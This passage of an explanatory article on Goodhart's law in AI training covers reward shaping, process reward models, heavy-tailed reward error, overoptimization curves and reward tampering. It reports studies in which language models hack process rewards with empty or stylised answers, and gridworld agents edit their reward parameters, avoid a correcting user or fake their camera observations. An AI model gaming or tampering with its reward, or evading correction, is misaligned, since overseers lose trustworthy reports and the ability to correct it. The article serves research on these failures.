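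In both cases the rewarded step helps cause the outcome, since a rider who never moves towards the goal will never arrive. But the agent can repeat the step many times, even though reaching the goal requires it only once.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for an intermediate step can stop an agent from pursuing the goal. In its example, a common state gives no reward, an intermediate state gives −1 per step, and a goal state gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state. If M is 100 and leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average, a full round takes 102 steps and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose a designer who knows that the intermediate state leads to the goal gives the agent a reward of 5 for each step there instead of −1. A full round then earns 105 in 102 steps, or about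 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion between a state's immediate reward and its prospect of future reward leads to this result, if M is large enough and the wait is long enough. The theorem covers only this example, but they expect similar problems wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and some promising but unrewarding state is easy to stay in.

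The confusion can also arise when the designer is careful. People who compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour tend to prefer the one that ends in a promising position. A common method of learning rewards from these choices assumes that people care only about what happens within the clips, so it learns to reward promising positions as if they were good in themselves.

### Why the extra rewards cancel

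Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to pay for progress without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t.

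To see what this does, add up the extra rewards along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, s_T, each with its discount:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens with γ²Φ(s₂) and every later potential, until only the two ends remain:

total extra reward = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential of every final state is zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, but γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero and the total is again −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

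*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the theorem, applies it to a toy version of the bicycle. Four positions in a row lead to the goal. The move into the goal has a reward of 100, and every other move has a reward of −1. If the designer adds 3 for each forward move before the last, going forward and back gives a total of 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat this forever. If the positions instead have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a forward move between them still adds 3, but a move back subtracts 3. Going forward and back then gives 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without a bonus. Klassen also gives the goal a potential of 9, so the potentials add 9 in total to every route from the first position to the goal.

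*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent can earn extra reward by going round in a loop, contrary to a common misstatement of this result. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent waits in a state with a potential of −10. Each step earns it 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1. The discounted total of waiting forever is 10, but the agent would get the same 10 at once by walking straight to a final state with potential 0, so it gains nothing by waiting.

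A cause proxy holds up under this kind of shaping because the agent doesn't ultimately maximize it. The agent gains reward when the proxy rises and loses that reward when the proxy falls, so over a whole run only the original reward distinguishes one policy from another. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts with different estimates of how good each action is. The potential works as a hint about where to look, and a bad hint can slow learning but doesn't change which policy is best.

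Klassen notes that a good potential approximates the total future reward the best policy would get from each state. In the example by Marklund and colleagues, rewarding the agent for the value of a closely related quantity produced the worst possible behaviour. Rewarding it only for changes in that quantity would have left the best policy unchanged.

### What the theorem does not cover

Under the theorem, shaping preserves the policies that are optimal for the original reward, even if that reward is flawed. DeepMind (2020) correctly explains the boat race as a case of shaping rewards that were not potential-based. But replacing the target rewards with potential-based ones would not have been enough, because the game did not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers would also have had to add a reward for finishing.

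Many ordinary bonuses also fall outside the theorem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward functions written by language models, notes that an agent can't repeatedly collect a one-time bonus for a milestone, but the bonus can still change which route it prefers. A bonus given at every step is worse, since it can teach the agent to put off finishing. Ng and colleagues proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other form of added reward is safe in every environment. Another form may be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer then has to know something about that environment.

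In tasks that end, all final states must also have a potential of zero, or at least the same potential. Suppose the bicycle could also end its run by crashing at the fourth position, and the crash kept that position's potential of 9 while the goal's potential was 0. The agent would then get 9 points for crashing that it wouldn't get for arriving. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), which applies the theorem to language-model agents, also requires the discount in the extra reward to match the discount in the return.

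Sources differ on whether the potential may change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on an earlier proof that it may, and keeps improving its potential throughout. *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed potential because the standard guarantee doesn't directly apply when the potential and the policy change together. A change is harmless only if the number the agent receives on entering a state is the same one it gives back on leaving, so that the two cancel.

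### Rewarding steps of reasoning

When a language model solves a mathematics problem step by step, an outcome reward checks only the final answer, while a process reward scores each step, usually with a second network called a process reward model. Correct steps help cause a correct answer, so the correctness of a step is a cause proxy. However, the trainer observes only the network's score for the step, which is an effect of the step. A process reward can therefore fail if the language model accumulates correct steps that don't lead to an answer, or if it finds incorrect steps that score well.

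Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of reward directly in *Stop Summation*. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual reasoning steps as right or wrong. They then trained three small Qwen models by reinforcement learning on about 8,000 mathematics problems. One version rewarded only correct final answers, and another used only the step scores from the process reward model. A mixed version used step scores throughout and also checked the final answers to a tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on five mathematics benchmarks.

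| Starting model | Before training | Final answers only | Step scores only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Rewarding step scores worked about as well here as rewarding final answers, and it took around 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark. The mixed version did best on all three models, although for Qwen2.5-Math-7B nearly all of its lead came from a single benchmark, AMC23. On the other four benchmarks, all three versions averaged between 45% and 46%.

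These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which makes the step scores look better than they were, because every run that used only step scores eventually went wrong. In the training curves for the Qwen2.5-Math models, this happened at step 270, when the step scores rose while the number of correct answers fell sharply. A developer with no correct answers to check against would not have known when to stop training.

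The step-score runs in the table use an unusual rule that judges a solution by its worst step. Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards, but when the runs did this, training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. The process reward model scored steps that thought about the problem higher than steps that attempted a solution, so the language model learned to think without solving anything. Much as with the bicycle, the reward gave credit for useful steps whether or not they led anywhere. Judging by the worst step fits the problem better because one wrong step can ruin a solution, and extra good steps can't make up for it.

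In the failure at step 270, by contrast, only the measurement improved. The language model learned to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. These answers contained no useful reasoning, but the process reward model gave them high scores because it reads from left to right and scores each step without information about whether more will follow.

Checking a tenth of the answers kept training stable in the main experiment, but not when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a run with Qwen2.5-7B. That run collapsed at step 365, within five updates of the first long, highly repetitive solutions that the answer checker marked as correct.

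Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found a much larger gap between score and accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, using only the scores of existing process reward models. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1 while accuracy stayed below 4%, and the researchers attributed 43% of the reward gain to changes in style. The language model wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning when trained with Skywork's process reward model, and wrote very little with Qwen's, which let it avoid mistakes.

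The Qwen scorer was already judging each solution by its worst step, so that rule doesn't prevent reward hacking on its own. The experiment was also a harsh test, because a model this small can solve few AIME problems and had little chance of earning a high score by solving problems correctly. Still, ordinary testing would not have revealed the weakness to style, because the scores of both process reward models usually changed by less than 0.1 when Tiwari and colleagues only reworded existing solutions.

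Outcome rewards held up better in these experiments, but models may be able to bypass them too. *VeriGate* (2026) describes them as hard to hack when the answer checker is trustworthy, though they don't show which steps helped. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science benchmarks, conjectures that outcome rewards teach models to guess an answer and then check it, since a correct guess gets the same reward as a derivation. The paper doesn't include the controlled training experiment that would test this. Such a guess may be fine for a user who wants only the answer, but if the user wants sound reasoning, a correct answer is an effect proxy and guessing is a bypass.

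Some recent methods try to keep the final answer as the goal and use potential-based rewards for the steps. *TACO* (2026) trains models to use tools. It estimates whether the model would answer correctly before and after each tool call and uses the difference as the reward, so a call is rewarded if it turns a wrong answer into a right one. *SHAPE* (2026) applies a similar idea to stages of reasoning, with a length-dependent discount to discourage long solutions. The theorem covers such a discount only if the return uses the same one. In *TACO*, the training algorithm also rescales each reward against other attempts at the same problem, so the extra rewards may not cancel exactly. *TACO* therefore uses the theorem to justify the form of its reward but claims no guarantee for the training as a whole.

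## How hard can a noisy measurement of the outcome be pushed?

An effect proxy without a bypass is a noisy measurement of the goal, M = G + error, where no lever affects the error. If the owner of the plumbing firm raises ratings by improving the repairs, the errors average out. The errors matter when she selects plumbers by rating, because the highest ratings tend to go to plumbers who were lucky as well as good. Best-of-n and idealized reinforcement learning also work by selection, so they have the same problem.

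### Good and lucky

Suppose the quality of a plumber's repairs is normally distributed, with a mean of 60 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 8. Each rating equals the quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 6. The ratings then have a variance of 64 + 36 = 100 and a correlation of 0.8 with quality.

For normal variables, the average G at a given M lies on a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Because the error is independent of G, that covariance is just the variance of G, so

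E[G | M] = 60 + (64/100) × (M − 60)

A plumber rated 80 has an expected quality of 72.8, and one rated 90 has an expected quality of 79.2, because on average 36% of any lead in the ratings is luck. This shrinkage towards the average is the regressional mechanism in Garrabrant's list.

Selecting from more plumbers still helps. The best-rated of 100 plumbers has a rating of about 85 and an expected quality of 76, and the best-rated of 1,000 has a rating of about 92 and an expected quality of 81. If the owner could see quality directly and chose the best plumber, the expected quality would be 80 from 100 plumbers and 86 from 1,000. Choosing by rating gets her 80% of the possible gain, however many plumbers there are.

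As selection gets stricter, the remaining plumbers keep getting better, but the rating becomes nearly useless for choosing among them. Its correlation with quality is 0.8 overall, 0.38 among the top 1% and 0.24 among the top one in a million. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that with normal errors this correlation falls to zero, but extremely slowly.

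### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. Height has a light tail, so if two people have a combined height of 4.2 metres, both are probably tall. Wealth has a heavy tail, so if two people have a combined wealth of $2 billion, one of them probably has nearly all of it. Formally, a distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. In a power law, a common heavy-tailed case, doubling t always divides that chance by about the same number.

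Suppose a repair is either good (G = 1) or bad (G = 0), with equal probability, and its score is M = G + error. In one version, the error is normal. In the other, it follows a power law, never falling below 1 and exceeding any larger x with probability 1/x³. Both errors have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The table gives the probability that a repair with a given score M is good in each version.

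| Score M | Normal error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 94% |
| 3 | 79% | 84% |
| 5 | 98% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 51% |

A score of 10 requires an error of 9 if the repair is good and 10 if it is bad. With normal error, an error of 9 is about 43,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the repair is almost certainly good. With power-law error, it is only 1.5 times as likely, so the score is weak evidence that the repair is good.

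Among the top scores, the correlation between score and quality can even turn negative. In this power law, errors above any threshold x average 1.5x. To score above 10, a bad repair, worth 0, needs an error above 10, so its average score is 15. A good repair, worth 1, needs an error above 9, which averages 13.5, so its average score is 14.5. Bad repairs in this group therefore score higher on average. Good repairs still make up 58% of the group, more than in a random sample, but selecting more strictly from it lowers that share towards 50%.

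El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar result for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the error follows a power law, the average goal value rises at first as selection gets stronger, then falls sharply back to where it would be with no selection. If the goal also follows a power law, the correlation between score and goal among the top scores depends on which has the heavier tail. It approaches 1 if the goal does, because extreme scores then come from extremely good cases, and turns negative if the error does.

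They also offer a rough rule for heavy-tailed error: if the overall correlation is ρ, selecting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This means keeping at least about half of the candidates when the correlation is 0.9, and at least 14% when it is 0.99. Safely picking the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule can be far stricter than necessary. In their example where both goal and error follow power laws, selection becomes counterproductive only at about the top one in four million.

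In their simulation of a recommendation algorithm, users' stated preferences drift towards whatever they have already seen, and the measure used to choose the algorithm underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the correlation between the measure and the true goal is 0.8, the same as between the plumbers' ratings and their quality. The algorithm that does best on the measure scores 986 on the goal, while the algorithm that does best on the goal scores 56,539.

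### Four regimes, and errors that depend on the goal

Real errors are seldom independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, by Majka and El-Mhamdi, drops the independence assumption and defines four outcomes of increasingly strict selection.

| Regime | Correlation among the top scores | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | rises to its maximum |
| Benign | falls to zero | rises to its maximum |
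| Weak | not part of the definition | stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | not part of the definition | falls to its minimum |

The plumbers' ratings are a benign case. The good-or-bad repairs with power-law error are a weak case, because the share of good repairs ends near 50%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang would call it strong, because they use "strong" to mean a negative correlation among the top scores.

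If the goal and the error are jointly normal, dependence changes little. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Among cases with M above a high threshold m, measured from the average, the goal is about

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × m

above its own average. With the plumbers' variances of 64 and 36, this slope is 0.64 if c = 0, 0.60 if c = 20 and 0.73 if c = −20. The numerator is the covariance of the goal and the proxy. In the jointly normal case, therefore, any proxy with a positive overall correlation keeps improving the goal.

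Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light, but they prove this only for joint normality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a counterexample in which ratings measure very good and very bad plumbers perfectly but have large, normally distributed errors, averaging zero, for middling ones. Nearly all of the very highest ratings belong to middling plumbers, so quality stops improving with selection even though every tail is light.

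Heavy-tailed errors can do more damage when they depend on the goal. In another example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal averages 1 and can't go below 0, and large errors are more likely when it is close to 0. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x², cases with M above 100 have an average goal of about 0.0001. If the chance is 1/x³, the average is about 0.000001. The lighter tail gives the worse result here because its large errors are rarer and require the goal to be even closer to 0.

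An ordinary check of the measurement could miss such a problem. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but a heavier tail when the goal is worse. Strict enough selection on the measurement then makes the goal arbitrarily bad on average.

### Why a penalty for straying can fail

Developers usually try to limit the effect of reward-model errors by penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point. They train the policy to maximize E[M] − β × KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. They hope the reward model is accurate on answers like those the starting policy gives.

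Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the error is heavy-tailed. A policy can then have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL divergence from the starting policy close to zero, but achieve no more of the goal than the starting policy did. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

The proof works by moving a little probability to extreme answers. Suppose the policy gives answers that score above a threshold t a total probability of 1/t. This adds roughly 1 or more to the average reward, since 1/t × t = 1. The KL divergence from the original policy is roughly 1/t times the logarithm of how many times more common those answers have become. If the chance of a score above t was originally 1/t³, the divergence is 0.37 nats at t = 10, 0.08 at t = 100 and 0.002 at t = 10,000. As t rises, the extreme answers become rarer and more extreme, and the policy gets the same extra reward with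 less divergence. Nearly all its other answers stay as they were, so it achieves the goal about as well as before.

The same trick requires a large KL divergence when the tail is light. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, it takes 5 nats at t = 10 and 50 at t = 100. Shifting the whole distribution raises the average by 1 with the least divergence, half a nat. If the score is the goal plus independent error, that shift raises both the goal and the error. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if the error is light-tailed and independent and the goal has no upper limit, the optimal policy achieves an arbitrarily high value of the goal when the penalty is weak enough.

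These theorems show which policies exist or are optimal, but a real training run may end at a different policy. Kwa and colleagues think KL is more likely to grow with reward than to shrink to zero. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed target. A policy that has reached the target can still gain reward by making its rare extreme answers more extreme, and it can offset the added KL by letting the quality of its ordinary answers slip.

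The researchers also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 random strings of tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings were heavy-tailed. Because random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, the researchers also searched for strings that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring string they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would increase KL divergence by 13 nats, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03.

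This is fairly good evidence that the penalty wasn't failing in the catastrophic way for these models. It is weaker evidence about larger models or agents with other kinds of reward. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Even if the scores are light-tailed, the error may still depend on the goal.

One remedy is to cap the reward, but this can distort a goal that really is heavy-tailed. A trading agent with clipped rewards, for example, gets the same reward for every loss beyond the clipping limit. Another remedy is to limit how much more likely optimization can make any answer. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* says this still gives positive utility where a KL penalty fails. Best-of-n has such a limit built in, because choosing from n samples can make any answer at most n times as likely.

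*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. In the power-law example, moving the threshold from 100 to 10,000 cuts the KL divergence from 0.08 to 0.002 but raises the order-2 Rényi divergence from 4.6 to 9.2. The paper proves that capping the Rényi divergence limits the gain in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions.

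They also tested the idea by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They raised the proxy scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping the signs, because ordinary reward models looked light-tailed and the test needed heavy tails. With the KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With the Rényi penalties, it typically rose and levelled off. Heavy-tailed scores of this kind harm only methods that respond to the size of the score. They would have made no difference to best-of-n, which uses only the ranking of the answers, because the transformation kept that ranking the same.

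### The overoptimization curves

In the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, the large "gold" reward model that stood in for human judges had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. With d standing for √KL, two formulas fitted the gold score as the pressure on a proxy increased:

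- Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model and the method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL is four times as large. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples, so computing power would run out long before then. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

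"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes part of the gap between proxy and gold scores to ordinary shrinkage, which keeps α below the slope of the proxy score. β describes the later fall in the gold score, which shrinkage can't cause. Larger proxy models had a steadily smaller β, so they could withstand more optimization. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with proxy size. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance.

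When optimized, a language model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given KL. It only kept the policy from moving as far, as stopping training early would, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

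Light-tailed errors don't produce this fall if they are independent of the goal, yet Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed errors in reward models. They think the errors probably depend on the goal, so that the answers a proxy overrates most also tend to be bad. This fits the extremal explanation that Gao and colleagues favour, since unfamiliar answers could be both worse and harder to score. It also fits a proxy that rewards a spurious feature such as length.

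The gold model is itself trained to approximate human judgments. If human judges prefer answers that only look right, that preference becomes part of the experiment's goal, so the curves leave out the error it causes.

### Later experiments

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer and larger models and worked out how the peak depends on the amount of data. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and the number of comparisons, D, ranged from 600 to 300,000. The gold score again depended on both data and pressure, and its peak grew roughly in line with √(log D), which rises by only 40% across that 500-fold range of D.

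Their theory explains the slow growth by treating optimization as choosing among normal draws. D comparisons cover at most 2D answers, and the policy has no information about any others. The best it can do is pick the best answer it has information about, and the best of N normal draws is at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. If the true reward has standard deviation σ, the policy has a KL budget of K, and a share p of all answers suits a given prompt, then

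gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pD)})

A developer should therefore let K grow with log D, which allows about 2.3 more nats for every tenfold increase in data. The formula doesn't give the budget itself, because p is unknown in practice. It also bounds the gain from above but doesn't explain why the gold score falls after its peak.

The data don't determine the exact shape of the curve. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log D) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak and log D explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, log D fitted slightly better. Both fitted far better than √D or D. The tests used best-of-n and an idealized version of reinforcement learning that reweights sampled answers, so they don't show what happens when training changes a policy's weights.

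Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes also helps a reward model withstand more optimization. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to the gold score. By this formula, each extra round adds less, but the gain never stops growing, though they expected the formula to fail for large k. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds against a gold model and found that overoptimization decreased, but that the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most robust approach, though it left less room for optimization.

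*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same rise and fall with ordinary best-of-n, and reduced the fall by penalizing unfamiliar answers. The method trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then lowers an answer's score when the prediction is poor, because the answer is probably unusual. With the penalty, performance kept improving as n grew. This supports the view that many of the harmful errors come from unfamiliar answers, although the penalty can also reject an answer that is unusual because it is good.

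*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the theorems about tails. They argue that nobody can write down the full goal of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can know the tail of the error or locate the breaking point in advance. They consider the strong regime a plausible default and call for a limit on optimization. They are right that a good correlation in ordinary data can't rule this regime out. But the theorems cover particular distributions, so they don't show that this regime is the default, and the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed.

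Developers can also watch for a decline by having people judge samples of answers as optimization pressure increases. This should work well for a gradual decline like the one Gao and colleagues measured, but less well for catastrophic Goodhart, where a policy might give an extreme answer once in 10,000 attempts. A sample of 1,000 answers would then contain no extreme answers about nine times out of ten.

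## When does an agent tamper with the measurement?

If a plumber's ratings are merely noisy, nothing the plumber does affects the errors. But a plumber who learns the password to the firm's ratings database can change the ratings without doing better work. Reward tampering is the machine version of this, in which an agent improperly influences the process that produces its own reward. Researchers have used causal graphs to work out which agents could gain by tampering, and to design agents that couldn't.

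### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram adds decision nodes and utility nodes to a causal graph (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*). Decision nodes stand for an agent's choices, utility nodes for the numbers whose expected sum it maximizes, and chance nodes for everything else. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent can observe before it chooses. All other arrows show causal influence.

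In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues use the example of Mr Jones, who wants green grass and decides whether to run his sprinkler. He would also gain from controlling the weather, since it affects the grass, but no arrow in the causal diagram leads from the sprinkler to the weather. An agent can gain reward by influencing a variable only if that variable lies on a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from a decision to a utility node. A variable that the agent can use in this way has an instrumental control incentive.

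The definition behind the test uses two copies of the agent's decision. One affects the world only through a variable V, and the other affects it in every other way. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on V if the first copy makes a difference to its utility. This can happen only if the decision influences V and V influences the utility, so the incentive is ruled out if no causal path runs from the decision through V to the utility.

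Finding a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists. An arrow means that one variable may depend on another, but the actual dependence may be zero. For example, if a reward function already gives the highest possible reward in every state, an agent that can edit the function gains nothing by doing so. The test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is.

A missing arrow is an assumption about the world, and the simple test covers only one agent making one decision. Everitt and colleagues describe a case where this test is misleading. In actor–critic learning, an actor picks actions and a critic scores them. The actor's diagram has no path through the state of the world to its score. But the critic learns to predict the reward that follows from each state, so the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state.

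### A robot that can edit its reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) applies these diagrams to two problems. An agent may tamper with its reward function, the program that turns information about the world into a number, or with the information that the program receives.

Real systems have come close to reward-function tampering. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score. Researchers have also put electrodes in the pleasure centre of rats' brains and let the rats switch them on by pressing a button. The rats kept pressing the button and forgot to eat and sleep.

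Everitt and colleagues study the problem in a gridworld, a small simulated floor of square tiles. A robot can push rocks and diamonds around, and its designer wants diamonds but not rocks in a goal area. The intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. The reward that the robot receives is

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

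The parameters start out wrong, with θ_rock at +1 and θ_diamond at −1. A user stands on one tile, and both parameters change to their intended values when the robot passes. Each parameter also has its own tile, and stepping on it flips that parameter's sign.

The designer wants the robot to use the path action → state of the world → reward, but the diagram also has a bypass, action → future parameters → reward. A standard reinforcement learning agent uses the bypass. It sets both parameters to +1, stays away from the user, and pushes everything into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks, the program then gives it a reward of 3 at every step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1.

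### Judging plans by the current reward function

One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this for programs that can rewrite their own code. At time k, a standard agent maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state at a later time t and Θ_t is the reward parameters at that time. The modified agent maximizes the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), which scores every future state with the parameters at time k. This removes the arrow from future parameters to the reward the agent maximizes.

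Another path may remain, because future parameters affect the agent's own future choices. An agent that now gets rewards for rocks could predict that, after a correction, it would start removing them from the goal area, which is a loss under its current parameters. If the agent takes such changes into account, it has a reason to keep its reward function as it is. In the gridworld, it avoids both the user and the parameter tiles and gathers rocks. The intended reward is then −2, lower than the tampering agent's.

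The agent can instead ignore changes to the parameters, choosing each action as if today's parameters would also determine all its later actions. This removes the arrow from future parameters to future actions in the diagram the agent plans with, leaving no path through the parameters. In the gridworld, the agent neither avoids the user nor touches the parameter tiles. The user is on its path, so it gets the correction and gathers the diamond. It doesn't seek the correction, so if the user were in a far corner, it might keep collecting rocks.

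Both versions assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can see the function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Both also assume that each reward function scores states of the world and not the future parameters themselves. The version in which the agent considers changes to its reward function also assumes that the function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might edit the function to learn something from the user's reaction.

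Which version is better depends on whether the designer worries more about accidental damage to the reward function or about an agent that resists correction. Everitt and colleagues note that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to the reward function, because it estimates the value of an action as if the agent will choose the best action afterwards. Some variants of SARSA may naturally consider these changes, because SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next.

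### Learning a reward that the agent can't influence

An agent that ignores future corrections also can't prepare for them. Direct learning avoids this by making the intended reward function the agent's objective. The agent doesn't know this function and treats what the user says or does as evidence about it. The diagram has no arrow from the user's data to the reward. The data can affect the reward only by changing the agent's later decisions, so the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative.

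In the gridworld, a direct learning agent that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers the diamond. It would ignore a source it knew to be untrustworthy. The same assumptions about privacy, states and information apply, but to the user's data instead of the reward function.

The designer must also give the agent a formula for how likely each message is under each possible intended reward. The agent can't learn this formula from experience because it never observes the intended reward. Suppose the agent initially thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, then receives a message that says "rocks". If the formula counts the message as a forgery that is equally likely under either reward, the agent's beliefs don't change. If the formula counts it as sincere and 99% reliable, the agent becomes 99% sure that the user wants rocks. A bad formula can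 also lead the agent to dismiss a genuine correction. An agent with a reason to seek information might do so in unpleasant ways, such as forcibly interrogating the user.

In the counterfactual approach, which needs no such formula, the agent estimates what its reward parameters would have been if a fixed, harmless policy had been in control, and it maximizes the reward those parameters give. Its real actions don't affect these hypothetical parameters. In the gridworld, the harmless policy could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers the diamond.

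This approach needs the same assumptions about the reward function as before. The agent must also be able to learn how corrections come about, and that process must work the same way in the real and hypothetical cases. The agent may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the harmless policy. For example, a user who learns something only because of what the agent did may be unable to pass it on to the agent.

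The table compares the agents once each has finished moving things, with one diamond and two rocks.

| Agent | Behaviour | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | makes both parameters +1 and collects everything | −1 |
| Current reward, considers changes | avoids the user and collects the rocks | −2 |
| Current reward, ignores changes | passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 |
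| Direct learning | visits the user and collects the diamond | 1 |
| Counterfactual reward | predicts the correction and collects the diamond | 1 |

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, so that an agent learns its reward by one of the uninfluenceable methods while ignoring future changes to the learning process. If that process went wrong, the user could switch it off and leave the agent with a fixed reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

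### Fake diamonds on the lens

A secure reward function can still receive false information. Everitt and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to have arrived, so the car stops driving.

In the gridworld version, the robot sees only four tiles, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens, and the fake stays in view as the robot moves. Trying to add a fifth fake clears them all. A standard agent fills its view with fake diamonds and then goes to look at the goal area. Its actions bypass the real diamonds through the path action → camera → observation → reward.

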